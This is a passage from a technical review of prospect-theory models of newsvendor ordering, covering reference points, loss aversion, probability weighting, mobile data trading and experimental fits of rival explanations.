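The term that contains λ has changed sign, so loss aversion now raises the order. When the reference point is zero profit, a small order is the safe choice because it limits what the buyer can lose. When the reference point is a standard order of 150 units, a small order is risky because the buyer may miss sales that the standard order would have covered. Loss aversion therefore gives the buyer a reason to order more than 75 low-margin units, which it could not do when losses were measured from zero profit.

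For the high-margin product with λ = 2.25, k is 112.5 + q/4 and the condition reads

9 − 12 · q/300 − 1.25 · 3 · (112.5 + q/4)/300 = 0

The solution is about 176 units for the high-margin product and, by symmetry, about 124 for the low-margin one. The students in the first experiment ordered 177 and 134 on average. The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 comes from Tversky and Kahneman's gambles, so no part of the calculation was fitted to the students' orders. Raising all demand by 900 doesn't change the comparison with mean demand, so the predictions for the high-demand experiment are 1,076 and 1,024. These are much closer to the students' orders of 1,093 and 1,022 than the predictions of 1,124 and 974 from a reference point of zero profit and an exponent of 0.88.

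For these two products the solution has a simple general form. The distance between the order and mean demand is

600 · (3 − λ)/(15 + λ)

for λ up to 3. When λ is 1 the distance is 75 and the buyer orders the benchmark quantity. When λ is 3 or more, the buyer orders exactly 150 of either product. Turning the formula round gives the λ that would produce each average order.

| Experiment | λ that matches the high-margin average | λ that matches the low-margin average |
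|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer and Cachon, first experiment | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Second experiment, demand 1 to 300 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Second experiment, demand 901 to 1,200 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Davis and Flicker, Cornell | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Davis and Flicker, Dallas | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Brokesova and colleagues | 2.7 | 2.4 |

The values for the first experiment were 3.8 and 0.17 with zero profit as the reference point and an exponent of 0.88, so this is a great improvement. It is less impressive than it looks, because any average order between mean demand and the benchmark corresponds to a λ between 1 and 3, and most published averages for λ fall in that range. The model would therefore have seemed plausible whatever the strength of the pull. It also predicts an equally strong pull at both margins, but every experiment that used Schweitzer and Cachon's program or a copy of it found a stronger pull at the low margin.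 The model can match those results only if the same students are more loss averse when a unit costs 9 than when it costs 3.

The idea also resembles one of the explanations that Schweitzer and Cachon favoured, that people start from mean demand and adjust too little. Both accounts assume that mean demand has a special role, but they differ in why people stop short of the benchmark. In the older account, the buyer would be glad to be shown a better order. In the newer one, the buyer dislikes the comparison with mean demand enough to give up expected profit, and might refuse the better order even after seeing the calculation. The newer account also ties the size of the adjustment to λ, which researchers can measure separately, while the older one leaves it open.

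### Adding diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting

The calculation so far leaves out two parts of prospect theory. One is diminishing sensitivity, which strengthens the pull toward mean demand. The first unit above mean demand offers an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 3. With linear value, the gain is worth three times as much as the loss. With an exponent of 0.88, it is worth only 3^0.88, or about 2.6, times as much, so a smaller λ is enough to keep the buyer at 150.

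Probability weighting works in the opposite direction. For an order above mean demand, with linear value and worthless leftovers, the condition becomes

p · w⁺(1 − F(q)) = c · [w⁺(1 − F(k)) + λ · w⁻(F(k))]

For an order below it, the condition is

p · w⁺(F(q)) = (p − c) · [w⁺(F(k)) + λ · w⁻(1 − F(k))]

The table shows the best orders with λ at 2.25 and the 1992 values for the other parameters.

| Buyer who compares each order with 150 units | High-margin order | Low-margin order |
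|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion only | 176 | 124 |
| Loss aversion and an exponent of 0.88 | 164 | 136 |
| Loss aversion and weighting | 182 | 118 |
| All three | 162 | 138 |

All four buyers show the pull-to-centre pattern. With zero profit as the reference point, the same loss aversion and probability weighting gave orders of 224 and 17. These figures are consistent with Uppari and Hasija's view that probability weighting would not change their findings.

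How loss averse must the buyer be for the pattern to appear at both margins? With true probabilities and linear value, λ must lie between 1 and 3. With the 1992 weighting functions, a sufficient condition for the two products in the running example is

1.77 < λ < 2.78

The upper limit keeps the buyer from ordering exactly mean demand. Consider again the first unit above 150 when a unit costs 3. The weight on the even chance of gaining 9 is 0.421, and the weight on the even chance of losing 3 is 0.454, because the estimated functions for gains and losses differ slightly. The unit is worth having if

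9 × 0.421 > λ × 3 × 0.454

which means that λ must be below 2.78. When a unit costs 9, the buyer asks instead whether to order one unit fewer than 150. That saves 9 if demand is low and forgoes 3 if demand is high, so the limit is the same. A buyer with a higher λ orders mean demand for both products.

The lower limit keeps the buyer from going all the way to the benchmark or past it. At 225 high-margin units, one more unit has three effects. It adds 9 if demand exceeds 225, and the weight on that 25% chance is 0.291. It makes losses larger by 3 if demand is below 168.75, and the weight on that chance is 0.494. Between the two, it makes a gain smaller by 3. If the buyer ignores the last effect, the unit is unattractive when

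λ × 3 × 0.494 > 9 × 0.291

or when λ is above 1.77. Ignoring one of the unit's disadvantages makes this test stricter than it has to be. With all three effects included, λ need only exceed about 1.57. The limit is above 1 because the weighting function makes a 25% chance of an extra sale look better than it is, and loss aversion has to make up for that before the order can fall below 225.

Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 and the meta-analytic mean of 1.955 are both inside the range, but the 2018 estimate of 1.31 from Walasek and colleagues falls below it. At 1.31, a buyer who weighted probabilities as in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 model would order more than 225 high-margin units and fewer than 75 low-margin ones. The roughly half of Americans whom Chapman and colleagues classed as loss tolerant would not show the pattern either. The model can explain an average order only if enough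 of the buyers included in it are loss averse.

The range also changes with the product. With true probabilities and demand uniform from zero, the buyer orders more than mean demand only if λ is below (p − c)/c, and less only if λ is below c/(p − c). When the price is 12, a buyer with λ = 2.25 therefore orders 150 units at every unit cost between about 3.70 and 8.30. The benchmark falls from about 208 to about 92 units as the cost rises between those two values.

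### Can a free choice of reference point explain anything?

When modellers can choose the reference point, a good fit may show only that they tried enough reference points to find one that worked. This is a reasonable concern about the whole debate from 2014 onwards. Zhao and Geng's claim that the general theory may succeed where a special case failed is almost bound to be true, because a general theory fits at least as well as any of its special cases. *Revisiting prospect theory and the newsvendor problem* (Shen, Zhao and Xie, 2017) returned to the reference point and the pull-to-centre pattern. To defend the theory, modellers need to find a reference point that fits, show that some other plausible ones don't, and explain the difference.

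Long and Nasiry's model is the most open to that criticism. With λ at 2.25 and η at 1, it produces the pattern at both margins only if β lies between about 0.22 and 0.56. A buyer with β = 0.75 would order about 111 high-margin units and 55 low-margin ones, too few of both. The model therefore rules out some order quantities for a buyer whose β is known. But nobody has measured β separately, and η is also free. Setting β to 0.38 and η to 0.47 reproduces both averages from the first experiment almost exactly, but this is no evidence for the model because it takes two adjustable numbers to match two observations.

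Many other reference points cannot move both products' orders towards mean demand, whatever the parameters. Uppari and Hasija prove that a buyer who measures from the lowest profit that any order could bring never orders more than the benchmark, and that one who measures from the highest never orders less. With an exponent of 0.88, the first buyer orders about 220 units of one product and 74 of the other, and the second buyer orders about 232 and 78. In each case, one order moves towards mean demand and the other moves away from it. Changing λ has no effect on either buyer's orders.

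A fixed profit target between these extremes explains orders only slightly better. In *The newsvendor model with non-zero reference point based on cumulative prospect theory*, Li, Zhang and Fang (2017) found that cumulative prospect theory can explain orders for high-profit items with any non-zero reference point. For low-profit items, it can do so only with a curved value function and a high enough reference point.

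If value is linear and λ exceeds 1, a target never raises the low-margin order above 75. Extra units lower profit when demand is weak, which is also when the buyer misses the target, so the buyer gives more weight to the days on which a larger order hurts. If the target is so high that the buyer misses it every day, all days count equally, and the buyer still has no reason to order more.

Curvature changes this because value is convex for losses. For a buyer who is sure to miss the target, a small extra loss matters less on a bad day than on a day that comes close. Suppose the target for the low-margin product is 450, the profit from selling 150 units. With an exponent of 0.88, the order rises to about 83, which is above the benchmark, as Li, Zhang and Fang's result implies, but still far below the students' 134.

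Another candidate is the highest profit the buyer can guarantee, which comes from ordering the minimum demand. Uppari and Hasija motivate it by evidence that people look for security, and they argue that it reconciles the traditional theory with the pull-to-centre pattern, since it is a fixed sum. Their proof holds, but it allows any positive value of λ. In the running example the minimum demand is zero, so the guaranteed profit is also zero and the model is the familiar one. With linear value, their thresholds for the two margins meet only at λ = 1, where the buyer orders the benchmark and there is no pull. With an exponent of 0.88, λ must lie between about 0.46 and 0.96 for the pull to appear. The buyer must then give a loss less weight than an equal gain, which makes this a poor defence of a theory known for loss aversion.

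In the high-demand experiment the guaranteed profit is well above zero, so losses become possible again, but they still don't explain the students' orders at the low margin. With λ at 2.25 and a linear value function, the predicted order is about 944 units, below the benchmark of 975, while the students ordered 1,022.

The next table compares the candidate reference points for one buyer, who has linear value, uses the true probabilities and has a λ of 2.25. Where the buyer also cares about expected profit, η is 1.

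| What the buyer compares profit with | High-margin order | Low-margin order | Pattern at both margins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, here also the guaranteed profit | 209 | 44 | No |
| Lowest or highest possible profit | 225 | 75 | No |
| Average profit of the same order (η = 1) | 156 | 37 | No |
| Halfway between the order's best and worst profit (η = 1) | 162 | 97 | Yes |
| What 300 units would have earned | 256 | 91 | No |
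| What 200 units would have earned | 200 | 113 | Yes |
| What 150 units would have earned | 176 | 124 | Yes |
| What 100 units would have earned | 187 | 100 | Yes |
| Students in the first experiment | 177 | 134 | Yes |

David Bell's 1985 theory of disappointment uses the average profit of the same order as the reference point. The theory resembles Herweg's model and fails for the same reason.

So being free to choose the reference point does not let a modeller explain every possible result. Most of the obvious monetary reference points fail at one margin or both, even when the modeller can adjust λ. The exception, Long and Nasiry's, needs two further parameters and a reference point that falls as the low-margin order rises.

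With a reference order, by contrast, loss aversion moves the buyer's order from the benchmark towards the reference order, so the pull-to-centre pattern can appear at both margins when the reference order lies between the two benchmarks, 75 and 225. Reference orders of 0 and 300 units lie outside that range and don't produce the pattern, because they move both orders in the same direction. Reference orders of 100 and 200 lie inside it and do produce the pattern at this level of loss aversion. The pattern therefore supports a reference order somewhere in the middle of the range, but does not by itself single out mean demand. Mean demand comes closest to the students' averages, and it also fitted best in Uppari and Hasija's statistical comparison of five models.

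Orders can reveal the reference order more directly, because a sufficiently loss-averse buyer orders exactly that quantity instead of only moving towards it. A buyer whose reference order is 100 units orders exactly 100 of the low-margin product when λ is 2.25, and one whose reference order is 200 orders exactly 200 of the high-margin product. If the reference order is 150, orders of exactly 150 should be common at both margins, and many should stay at 150 when the unit cost changes.

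## Buying mobile data before demand is known, 2017

A retailer hopes for high demand, but someone who buys a product for their own use may fear it, because needing more than expected means paying more. Mobile phone users are in this position when they choose how much extra data to buy before they know how much they will use. In *Mobile Data Trading*, Yu, Cheung and colleagues (2017) used prospect theory to work out how much these users would buy and how much users with spare data would sell.

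### The market in Hong Kong

In December 2013, the phone operator China Mobile Hong Kong announced a market for unused data, according to The Register's *Used all your mobile data?* (2013). Customers on one of its 4G plans could use an app called 2cm to sell each other part of their monthly allowance, in units of 1 GB, at any price from HK$15 to HK$60. South China Morning Post's *China Mobile Hong Kong users can sell unused data capacity* adds that the plans came with 1 GB or 5 GB a month, and that buyers had to use the data in the month they bought it. According to Mobile World Live, the operator charged sellers HK$15 per GB after an introductory period, so a sale at the lowest price earned the seller nothing.

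Users who exceed their allowance pay the operator HK$60 per GB, so they have no reason to pay another user more than that. Only sellers could post prices on the real platform, and buyers had to keep checking for an acceptable one. On 22 June 2016, 4,740 GB were on offer at the lowest price, so anyone asking more had little chance of selling.

Yu and colleagues add a list of buyers' offers to the market. A user in their model can immediately buy at the lowest asking price or sell at the highest offer, and trades too little to change either price. The user also ignores the chance to trade again later in the month. This simplification may be reasonable, since 31 of the 51 customers surveyed in *Economics of Mobile Data Trading Market* (Yu, Cheung and Huang, 2020) traded only once per billing cycle. The 2020 paper also explains how the market price forms, but its users maximise expected payoffs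 and do not follow prospect theory.

### The user's problem

Write Q for the data the user has left, q for the amount bought, c for the price per GB and b for the operator's charge per GB of excess use, which acts as a shortage penalty. If the user turns out to need x, the financial result is

π(q, x) = −c · q − b · max(x − Q − q, 0)

Demand takes one of several possible values xᵢ, each with a known probability Pᵢ. With R as the reference point, the user chooses q to maximise

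U(q) = Σ w(Pᵢ) · v(π(q, xᵢ) − R)

The value function v has the same form as before, and w is Prelec's weighting function with parameter α. If δ, λ and α all equal 1, the user minimises expected cost. Yu and colleagues call this case expected utility, although it covers only users with linear utility.

Suppose a user has 3 GB left and will need either 2 GB or 5 GB, with a 20% chance of needing 5 GB. If the user buys no extra data and demand is high, the 2 GB shortage costs HK$120. Each extra GB, up to 2 GB, saves HK$60 with probability 0.2, so an expected-utility user buys the full 2 GB if the price per GB is below HK$12 and nothing if it is above. This is the same critical fractile rule as before. Because nothing is sold and leftover data are worthless, the fractile with a shortage penalty becomes (b − c)/b, which equals 80% at a price of HK$12.

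Prospect theory also requires a reference point, and Yu and colleagues consider two, both based on the user's result without trading. The high reference point is zero, the result if demand is low, and the low one is −120, the result if demand is high.

### Why half a purchase can be the worst choice

With a reference point of zero, every payment is a loss, and the value function is convex for losses. The table uses an exponent of 0.8, true probabilities and a price of 8 per GB. It leaves out λ because λ multiplies every value by the same factor.

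| Data bought | Result if demand is low | Result if demand is high | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 GB | 0 | −120 | −9.21 |
| 1 GB | −8 | −68 | −10.07 |
| 2 GB | −16 | −16 | −9.19 |

Buying 1 GB is worse than buying nothing or 2 GB. The user pays something even in a good month and still faces a large charge in a bad one. Because the first dollars of a loss hurt most, the user would rather risk one large loss by buying nothing, or remove the risk by buying 2 GB, than combine a small certain loss with a chance of a larger one.

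The usual method of looking for the quantity at which value stops rising would therefore find a minimum. Yu and colleagues instead divide the possible purchases into intervals, with a boundary wherever the purchase exactly covers one of the possible demands. Value is convex in q within each interval, so the best choice lies at one end, and the user only has to compare buying nothing with buying exactly enough for each level of demand above the current allowance. Buying more than enough for the highest possible demand adds cost and saves nothing. *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* (2026) studies problems of this kind with several decision makers whose choices affect one another.

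With two possible demands, the user covers the whole shortfall if

c < b · [w(P)/(w(P) + w(1 − P))]^(1/δ)

where P is the probability of high demand. With true probabilities and an exponent of 0.8, the highest acceptable price in the example is about 8, compared with 12 for the expected-utility user. Diminishing sensitivity makes the user more willing to gamble on not needing the data.

The low reference point reverses this. The user now treats a charge of 120 as normal, so every smaller cost is a gain. Value is concave for gains, and buying data reduces the difference between good and bad months. Below a price of 12, both this user and the expected-utility user buy the full 2 GB. Above 12, the expected-utility user buys nothing, but this user still buys about 0.59 GB at a price of 15 and about 0.09 GB at a price of 20. On a platform that sells only whole gigabytes, these amounts would become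 1 GB and nothing, so the effect could be hard to see in real purchases.

Yu and colleagues offer no evidence on which reference point users have. They note that hardly any research has estimated reference points, and they use zero in their app and in most of their calculations. Zero seems reasonable for a customer who rarely exceeds the allowance, but someone who pays excess charges most months might well compare costs with their usual bill instead.

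### Loss aversion affects sellers

λ does not appear in the buyer's condition with either reference point, because the results are either all losses or all gains.

Selling data, unlike buying it, can produce either a gain or a loss when the reference point is zero. The user in the example can spare 1 GB if demand is low, so the revenue from selling it is a gain. If demand is high, the user has to replace the gigabyte at 60 and loses even more than without the sale. An expected-utility user sells the whole gigabyte at any price above 12. At a price of 10, a user with an exponent of 0.8 and true probabilities sells all of it when λ is 1, about 0.66 GB when λ is 1.5 and 0.13 GB when λ is 2.

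Yu and colleagues conclude that a prospect-theory user with the high reference point is more willing to sell than an expected-utility user. This is true when λ is 1, but not in general. If value is linear, the lowest price at which the user sells is

λbP/(1 − P + λP)

or 20 in the example when λ is 2. Even with an exponent of 0.8, a user with λ at 2 sells the whole gigabyte only if the price is above about 14. Diminishing sensitivity encourages the sale and loss aversion discourages it, so the comparison depends on the size of each.

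With the low reference point, the same user sells all or nothing, and sells only if the price is at least about 27. This supports Yu and colleagues' conclusion that a low reference point discourages selling. The user treats a bill of 120 as normal, and selling data risks a larger one.

### Protection against unlikely demand

Probability weighting makes buyers more willing to buy when high demand is unlikely and less willing when it is likely. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a value-function exponent of 0.8, a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 2 and a reference point of zero. As weighting becomes stronger (α falls), the highest price a buyer accepts rises if the probability of high demand is 20%, stays the same if it is 50% and falls if it is 80%.

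The table separates the effect of probability weighting from that of diminishing sensitivity. It shows the highest acceptable price per GB when excess use costs 60. The prices are calculated using the paper's formula with an exponent of 0.8 and an α of 0.68, the average α from the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues.

| Chance of high demand | Expected utility | Diminishing sensitivity only | Weighting only | Both |
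|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 12.0 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| 50% | 30.0 | 25.2 | 30.0 | 25.2 |
| 80% | 48.0 | 45.4 | 44.1 | 40.9 |

With a 5% chance of running short, probability weighting makes the user willing to pay more than an expected-utility user would. With a 20% chance, diminishing sensitivity slightly outweighs probability weighting, and α would have to be below about 0.63 for the user to pay more than 12. Yu and colleagues say that prospect-theory users are more willing to buy when high demand is unlikely. At least when the reference point is zero, this is true only if probability weighting outweighs diminishing sensitivity. With a minimum price of HK$15, none of these users would buy protection against a 5% chance of running short.

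Yu and colleagues' formula weights the probability of each demand level separately, as in the 1979 version of prospect theory. A user who covers the whole shortfall pays the same amount whether demand is high or low, but the two weights on that certain cost add up to less than 1. At a 20% chance of high demand they add up to 0.95, which makes the purchase look slightly cheaper than it is. Cumulative prospect theory would give a certain cost a weight of exactly 1. The difference is small in this table, except near a 50% chance of high demand, where the cumulative version would lower the acceptable price with probability weighting alone from 30 to about 27.5.

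Weighting each probability separately causes a larger problem in the Android app that Yu and colleagues built to recommend trades. The app predicts demand for the rest of the month from the same part of several earlier months, and gives each earlier month an equal probability. Every possible demand then receives the same weight, so w multiplies the whole sum by a constant, and the app gives the same recommendation whatever value of α the user sets.

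### What the simulations measured

Yu and colleagues' results come from equations and simulated users. They planned to collect data on real trades through the app, but the 2017 paper reports no observed purchases.

The simulations covered 1,000 billing cycles of 30 periods each, with a monthly allowance of 2 GB and average monthly demand of 2 GB. They compared three types of user. The first had a linear value function and a loss aversion parameter (λ) of 2, the second had a value function with an exponent of 0.8 and no loss aversion, and the third followed expected utility. The reference point was zero. In this comparison, the buying and selling prices each rose by a dollar with probability 0.1 in every period, fell by a dollar with probability 0.1, and otherwise stayed the same.

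The expected-utility user earned the highest average profit. The loss-averse user's worst month was better than the other users' worst months, and the user with diminishing sensitivity traded more and so had the best single month. Trading with the app halved the expected-utility user's net payment compared with not trading. Part of this saving came from buying when prices were low and selling when they were high, so it does not measure how well the user judged future demand.

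The app also estimates a user's preferences. It asks for the highest price at which the user would buy enough data for the worst case, and the lowest price at which the user would sell everything not needed in the best case. Because λ cancels from the buying decision, the buying price gives only δ, which is then used with the selling price to find λ. The method assumes that α and the reference point are known, and both estimates will be wrong if the assumed reference point is wrong.

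### One unit, with every cost counted as a loss

A smaller example shows the effect of probability weighting without the market's complications. A buyer can pay 1 for a unit it may not need. Without it, the buyer has a 0.05 probability of running short, which would cost 12. Value is linear, the reference point is zero, and a certain cost has a weight of 1, as in cumulative prospect theory.

The expected cost of going without is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6, so an expected-utility buyer declines to pay 1 to avoid it. The 1992 weighting function for losses turns 0.05 into about 0.111, which raises the weighted cost to about 1.34, so a prospect-theory buyer pays the 1.

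If running short costs only 1.2 but has a probability of 0.9, the expected cost is 1.08, so the expected-utility buyer pays for the unit. The prospect-theory buyer gives that probability a weight of only about 0.775, which lowers the weighted cost to 0.93, and does not buy the unit.

Loss aversion does not affect either choice. The buyer compares −λ · 1 with −λ · b · w⁻(P), where b is the cost of running short, and the loss-aversion coefficient λ cancels from both sides.

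λ matters again if the buyer treats the purchase as normal and uses a cost of 1 as the reference point. Buying then brings neither a gain nor a loss. When running short costs 1.2, going without brings a gain of 1 with probability 0.1 and a loss of 0.2 with probability 0.9. Its value is

w⁺(0.1) · 1 − λ · w⁻(0.9) · 0.2 = 0.186 − 0.155λ

This is positive when λ is 1, so the buyer declines the unit, and negative when λ is 2.25, so the buyer pays for it. The sign changes when λ is about 1.2.

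Assuming that value is linear overstates the buyer's willingness to pay in the case with a 5% risk. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88 and a reference point of zero, the highest acceptable price falls from 1.34 to 0.99, just too low for the purchase. Tversky and Kahneman's data give nearly the same answer. Their median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a certain loss of $8, which corresponds to a price of 0.96 for a possible loss of 12. Both prices are well above the expected cost of 0.6, so probability weighting still raises willingness to pay, though not enough to justify this purchase.

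Across Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 80% of the students' choices were risk averse when the probability of a loss was 10% or less, and 87% were risk seeking when it was 50% or more. But the students were choosing between certain amounts and gambles with stated odds. A phone user has to estimate the chance of running short from past use, and may ignore a risk of 5%. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people can either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether.

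### Why a retailer is different

Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1979 that overweighting small probabilities may help explain why people like both insurance and gambling. An extra unit of data is insurance for the user, while a retailer that stocks an extra unit for a rare day of high demand is doing something more like buying a lottery ticket.

Suppose a retailer pays 1 for a unit that sells for 12 with probability 0.05 and is otherwise worthless. The cost and the expected benefit are the same as for the data user facing a 5% risk, and a profit maximiser declines in both cases. But the retailer gains 11 if the unit sells and loses 1 if it does not. With linear value and the 1992 weights, the unit is worth

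w⁺(0.05) · 11 − λ · w⁻(0.95) · 1 = 1.45 − 0.85λ

The retailer stocks the unit if λ is below about 1.7 and declines if λ is 2.25. The data user with the same preferences buys at any λ, because both the price and the charge for running short are losses. If the retailer earned enough elsewhere to rule out a loss, λ would not affect its decision either, and the weighted order condition would apply. The chance of selling the unit would then be worth 1.58, which is more than the unit costs.

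Diminishing sensitivity to gains also has opposite effects on the two buyers. It lowers the retailer's order but raises the data user's purchase, because an extra unit costs the user money in good months and saves money in bad ones. The effect on a retailer with a shortage penalty is somewhere between these two.

Nagarajan and Shechter's 2014 result is about retailers, so it does not settle how people buy for their own needs. Still, the students' orders in the retail experiments did not move in the direction that probability weighting predicts, which is a reason for caution. If phone users reacted to prices as weakly as the students did to margins, they would buy too little protection when it was cheap and too much when it was expensive.

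## Which model fits individual buyers, 2008 to 2019

A buyer who compares every order with mean demand shows the pull-to-centre pattern at both margins, but so do several other kinds of buyer, some of whom are not loss averse. The average order at each margin in an experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so researchers looked for evidence that could, including each person's orders.

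### Explanations without prospect theory

The oldest rival explanation is anchoring, in which buyers start from mean demand and adjust too little towards the benchmark. Anchoring does not specify how much buyers adjust, so it is easy to fit to data and hard to refute.

Buyers may instead dislike any mismatch between order and demand. Suppose each unit of mismatch, whether left over or missing, costs the buyer κ in discomfort on top of any money lost. An extra unit then costs κ more if it stays on the shelf and brings κ more if it sells, so the best order satisfies

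F(q) = (p − c + κ)/(p − s + 2κ)

As κ grows, the right-hand side approaches one half and the order approaches mean demand. This pull toward the mean is equally strong at both margins, which does not match the first experiment. Fitting the average order of 177 units at the high margin requires a κ of about 11, while fitting the average of 134 units at the low margin requires a κ of about 22, nearly twice the selling price.

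Ho, Lim and Cui (2010) let the two kinds of mismatch hurt by different amounts. If h is the psychological cost of a leftover unit, and the psychological cost of a shortage enters in the same way as the penalty b, the condition becomes

F(q) = (p − c + b)/(p − s + b + h)

*Impulse Balance in the Newsvendor Game* (Ockenfels and Selten, 2013) reports that Ho, Lim and Cui found this model explained orders and profits better than profit maximisation or the version with equal costs. Both alternatives are special cases of the model, so some of the improvement was inevitable.

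If b and h can both vary, the model can reproduce both averages from the first experiment, but only with a b of about 16 and an h of about 14. A leftover unit would then cause more discomfort than losing its whole selling price of 12. In the high-demand experiment, a leftover unit cost the same as before, but the same calculation gives a b of about 7 and an h of about 6. The two experiments used different students, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

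The balance between the two costs also varies between experiments. Ho, Lim and Cui's subjects deviated more from the benchmark at high margins, which in this model implies a relatively large cost of leftovers, but the students in the first experiment deviated more at low margins. Zhang and Siemsen attributed this asymmetry mostly to the design of each experiment, so a ratio of h to b estimated in one laboratory may not hold in another.

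Ren and Croson (2013) proposed that buyers are overconfident, meaning that they believe their estimate of demand is more precise than it is. A buyer who acts as if demand were sure to fall between about 97 and 203 orders 177 high-margin units, because three-quarters of that narrower range lies below 177. This mistake seems more natural for a manager with a sales forecast than for a student who has just read that every quantity from 1 to 300 is equally likely.

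### Random errors

Su's 2008 model needs no bias towards mean demand. The buyer chooses better orders more often than worse ones but does not always find the best. The probability of choosing q is proportional to

e^(E[π(q, x)]/τ)

where τ measures the amount of error. When demand is uniform, orders follow a bell curve centred on the benchmark and cut off at the ends of the demand range. A benchmark of 225 leaves 225 units of room for errors below it and only 75 above, so errors lower the average order. At a benchmark of 75 they raise it.

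The errors have to be very large to explain the first experiment. An average order of 177 requires a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 132 units before the cut-off, and a student would then order zero units about a quarter as often as the benchmark quantity. If the errors were independent from round to round, a student would repeat the previous order less than 1% of the time, but students actually did so about 64% of the time.

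In *Do Random Errors Explain Newsvendor Behavior?* (2010), Kremer, Minner and Van Wassenhove tested the explanation by removing the retail setting from one version of their task. In the retail version, the participant ordered between 100 and 700 units and saw a table with the profit for every combination of order and demand. In the other version, the same table described seven lotteries labelled A to G, and a random number replaced demand. In the example from the instructions, an order of 200 units (lottery B) pays the most on average, €8.07. An order of 400 units (lottery D), which equals mean demand, pays an average of €7.00.

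Random errors depend only on the payoffs, so the story should not affect what people choose, but it did. Kremer and colleagues concluded that people use strategies that tie the order directly to demand, such as anchoring on the mean.

Their result is also hard to explain with versions of prospect theory in which the reference point is a sum of money, because buyers in those versions respond only to payoffs too. A model in which the buyer compares each order with mean demand fits the result better, because the lotteries have no mean demand. A later experiment by Brokesova, Deck and Peliova seems to be evidence against this model, because people who set a price in a game with the same payoffs behaved much like people who ordered stock. But the people setting prices still chose a number from a range with an obvious midpoint and then compared it with a random number from that range, whereas people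 choosing among the lettered lotteries had no such comparison to make.

### Averages and individuals

All these explanations address the average order. An average of 180 high-margin units could come from a group in which everyone orders 180 or one in which half order 130 and half order 230. In the second group, nobody orders a quantity between mean demand and the benchmark.

Lau, Hasija and Bearden examined individual orders in *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered* (2014), using the high-margin and low-margin conditions of Bolton and Katok's 2008 experiment and repeating both with new subjects. The pull-to-center pattern appeared in the average orders but did not adequately describe individual subjects. Uppari and Hasija report that between 28% and 45% of subjects in the four experiments had an average order outside the range from mean demand to the benchmark. The share was between 56%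 and 76% when each subject was judged by their most frequent order instead.

Chance alone is unlikely to produce so many exceptions. Uppari and Hasija estimate that a single order typically differs from a subject's usual level by 14 to 17 units. If these differences are independent, the average of 20 orders should be within about 4 units of that level in two cases out of three, and the range in question is 25 units wide. Subjects near its edge would sometimes fall outside by accident, but hardly a third of all subjects. (People who repeat the same mistaken order for many rounds would weaken this argument.)

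In their standard forms, anchoring, dislike of mismatch, random error and overconfidence predict that every buyer will order too little of the high-margin product and too much of the low-margin one. A mixture of risk-averse and risk-seeking buyers produces varied orders, but no buyer in it shows this pattern. Uppari and Hasija examined data from Käki and colleagues' 2015 replication of the first experiment, in which each subject faced both margins, and found that 68% of subjects showed the pattern. A satisfactory model therefore has to allow for both buyers who show it and buyers who don't.

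Ho, Lim and Cui's model can account for differences between buyers if the psychological costs vary from person to person. A buyer with a psychological cost of 6 for each leftover unit (h) and zero for each unit of unmet demand (b) orders 150 high-margin units and 50 low-margin ones, too few of both. A buyer with equal costs orders too few high-margin units and too many low-margin ones. Uppari and Hasija compared only versions of prospect theory, so they did not test this model.

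### Five reference points compared

In each of Uppari and Hasija's versions, buyers order different quantities because their loss aversion differs. With mean demand as the reference point, the most loss-averse buyers order the mean, and those with a λ below 1 go past the benchmark. The other four reference points are Long and Nasiry's weighted average of an order's best and worst profit, the average profit of the same order, the guaranteed profit, and the profit from ordering the maximum demand.

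The first data set comes from Bolton and Katok's laboratory experiment, with 38 subjects and 100 rounds. Twenty bought at a cost of 9 with demand between 50 and 150, and 18 bought at a cost of 3 with demand between 0 and 100. The price was 12 for both groups. The second is the replication by Lau, Hasija and Bearden, who recruited 174 people through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk and had each order for 20 rounds. Every subject in both data sets faced only one margin.

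Uppari and Hasija assume that each order equals the best order given the buyer's λ, plus a random error. Estimating a separate λ for each buyer would take too many parameters, so they assume that λ follows a gamma distribution (a flexible curve over positive numbers) across buyers and estimate the distribution's shape. In all five versions, buyers also care about expected profit, with weight η.

They then divided the subjects at random, using the orders of 60% to estimate the distribution of λ, those of another 20% to choose η, and those of the last 20% to test the predictions. They repeated this with 1,000 random divisions. Because the test uses people whose orders were not used in the fitting, extra parameters that only capture chance patterns in the data do not improve a model's test results.

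The table shows each version's prediction error, in units, for products with a demand range 100 units wide, and the share of subjects each version describes best.

| What the buyer compares profit with | Error, laboratory | Error, online | Best for, laboratory | Best for, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What mean demand would have earned | 16.4 | 20.9 | 50% | 56% |
| Weighted average of the order's best and worst profit | 17.2 | 22.0 | 16% | 16% |
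| What maximum demand would have earned | 21.0 | 25.7 | 5% | 7% |
| Guaranteed profit | 21.2 | 26.2 | 13% | 6% |
| Average profit of the same order | 23.7 | 25.7 | 16% | 15% |

The mean-demand model has the lowest error in every column. Its error is 5% to 31% lower than the other models' in the laboratory data and 5% to 20% lower in the online data. The 5% figure is more informative because it is the lead over the second-best model, Long and Nasiry's, and amounts to about one unit.

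These errors look large partly because Uppari and Hasija compare each subject's average order with the predicted order of a buyer whose λ is drawn at random. Under this measure, even a model that perfectly reproduced the spread of the subjects' averages would have an error of about 1.4 times their standard deviation, which is larger than the error of a model that predicted the correct overall average for every subject. Uppari and Hasija's main criterion, the likelihood, does not have this defect. It measures how probable each model makes the orders that people actually placed, and mean demand also ranks first on this criterion in both data sets.

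They report that the lead in likelihood is highly significant, with p-values below 0.001. Those p-values deserve little weight because the 1,000 divisions reuse the same 38 or 174 people and so are not independent tests. Adding more divisions would make almost any steady difference look significant.

Most of the evidence for mean demand as the reference point comes from the low-margin subjects. When Uppari and Hasija fitted the two margins separately, mean demand gave a clearly better fit at the low margin, but at the high margin its advantage over the guaranteed profit was too small to be significant. Loss aversion pushes the order in opposite directions under the two reference points only at the low margin.

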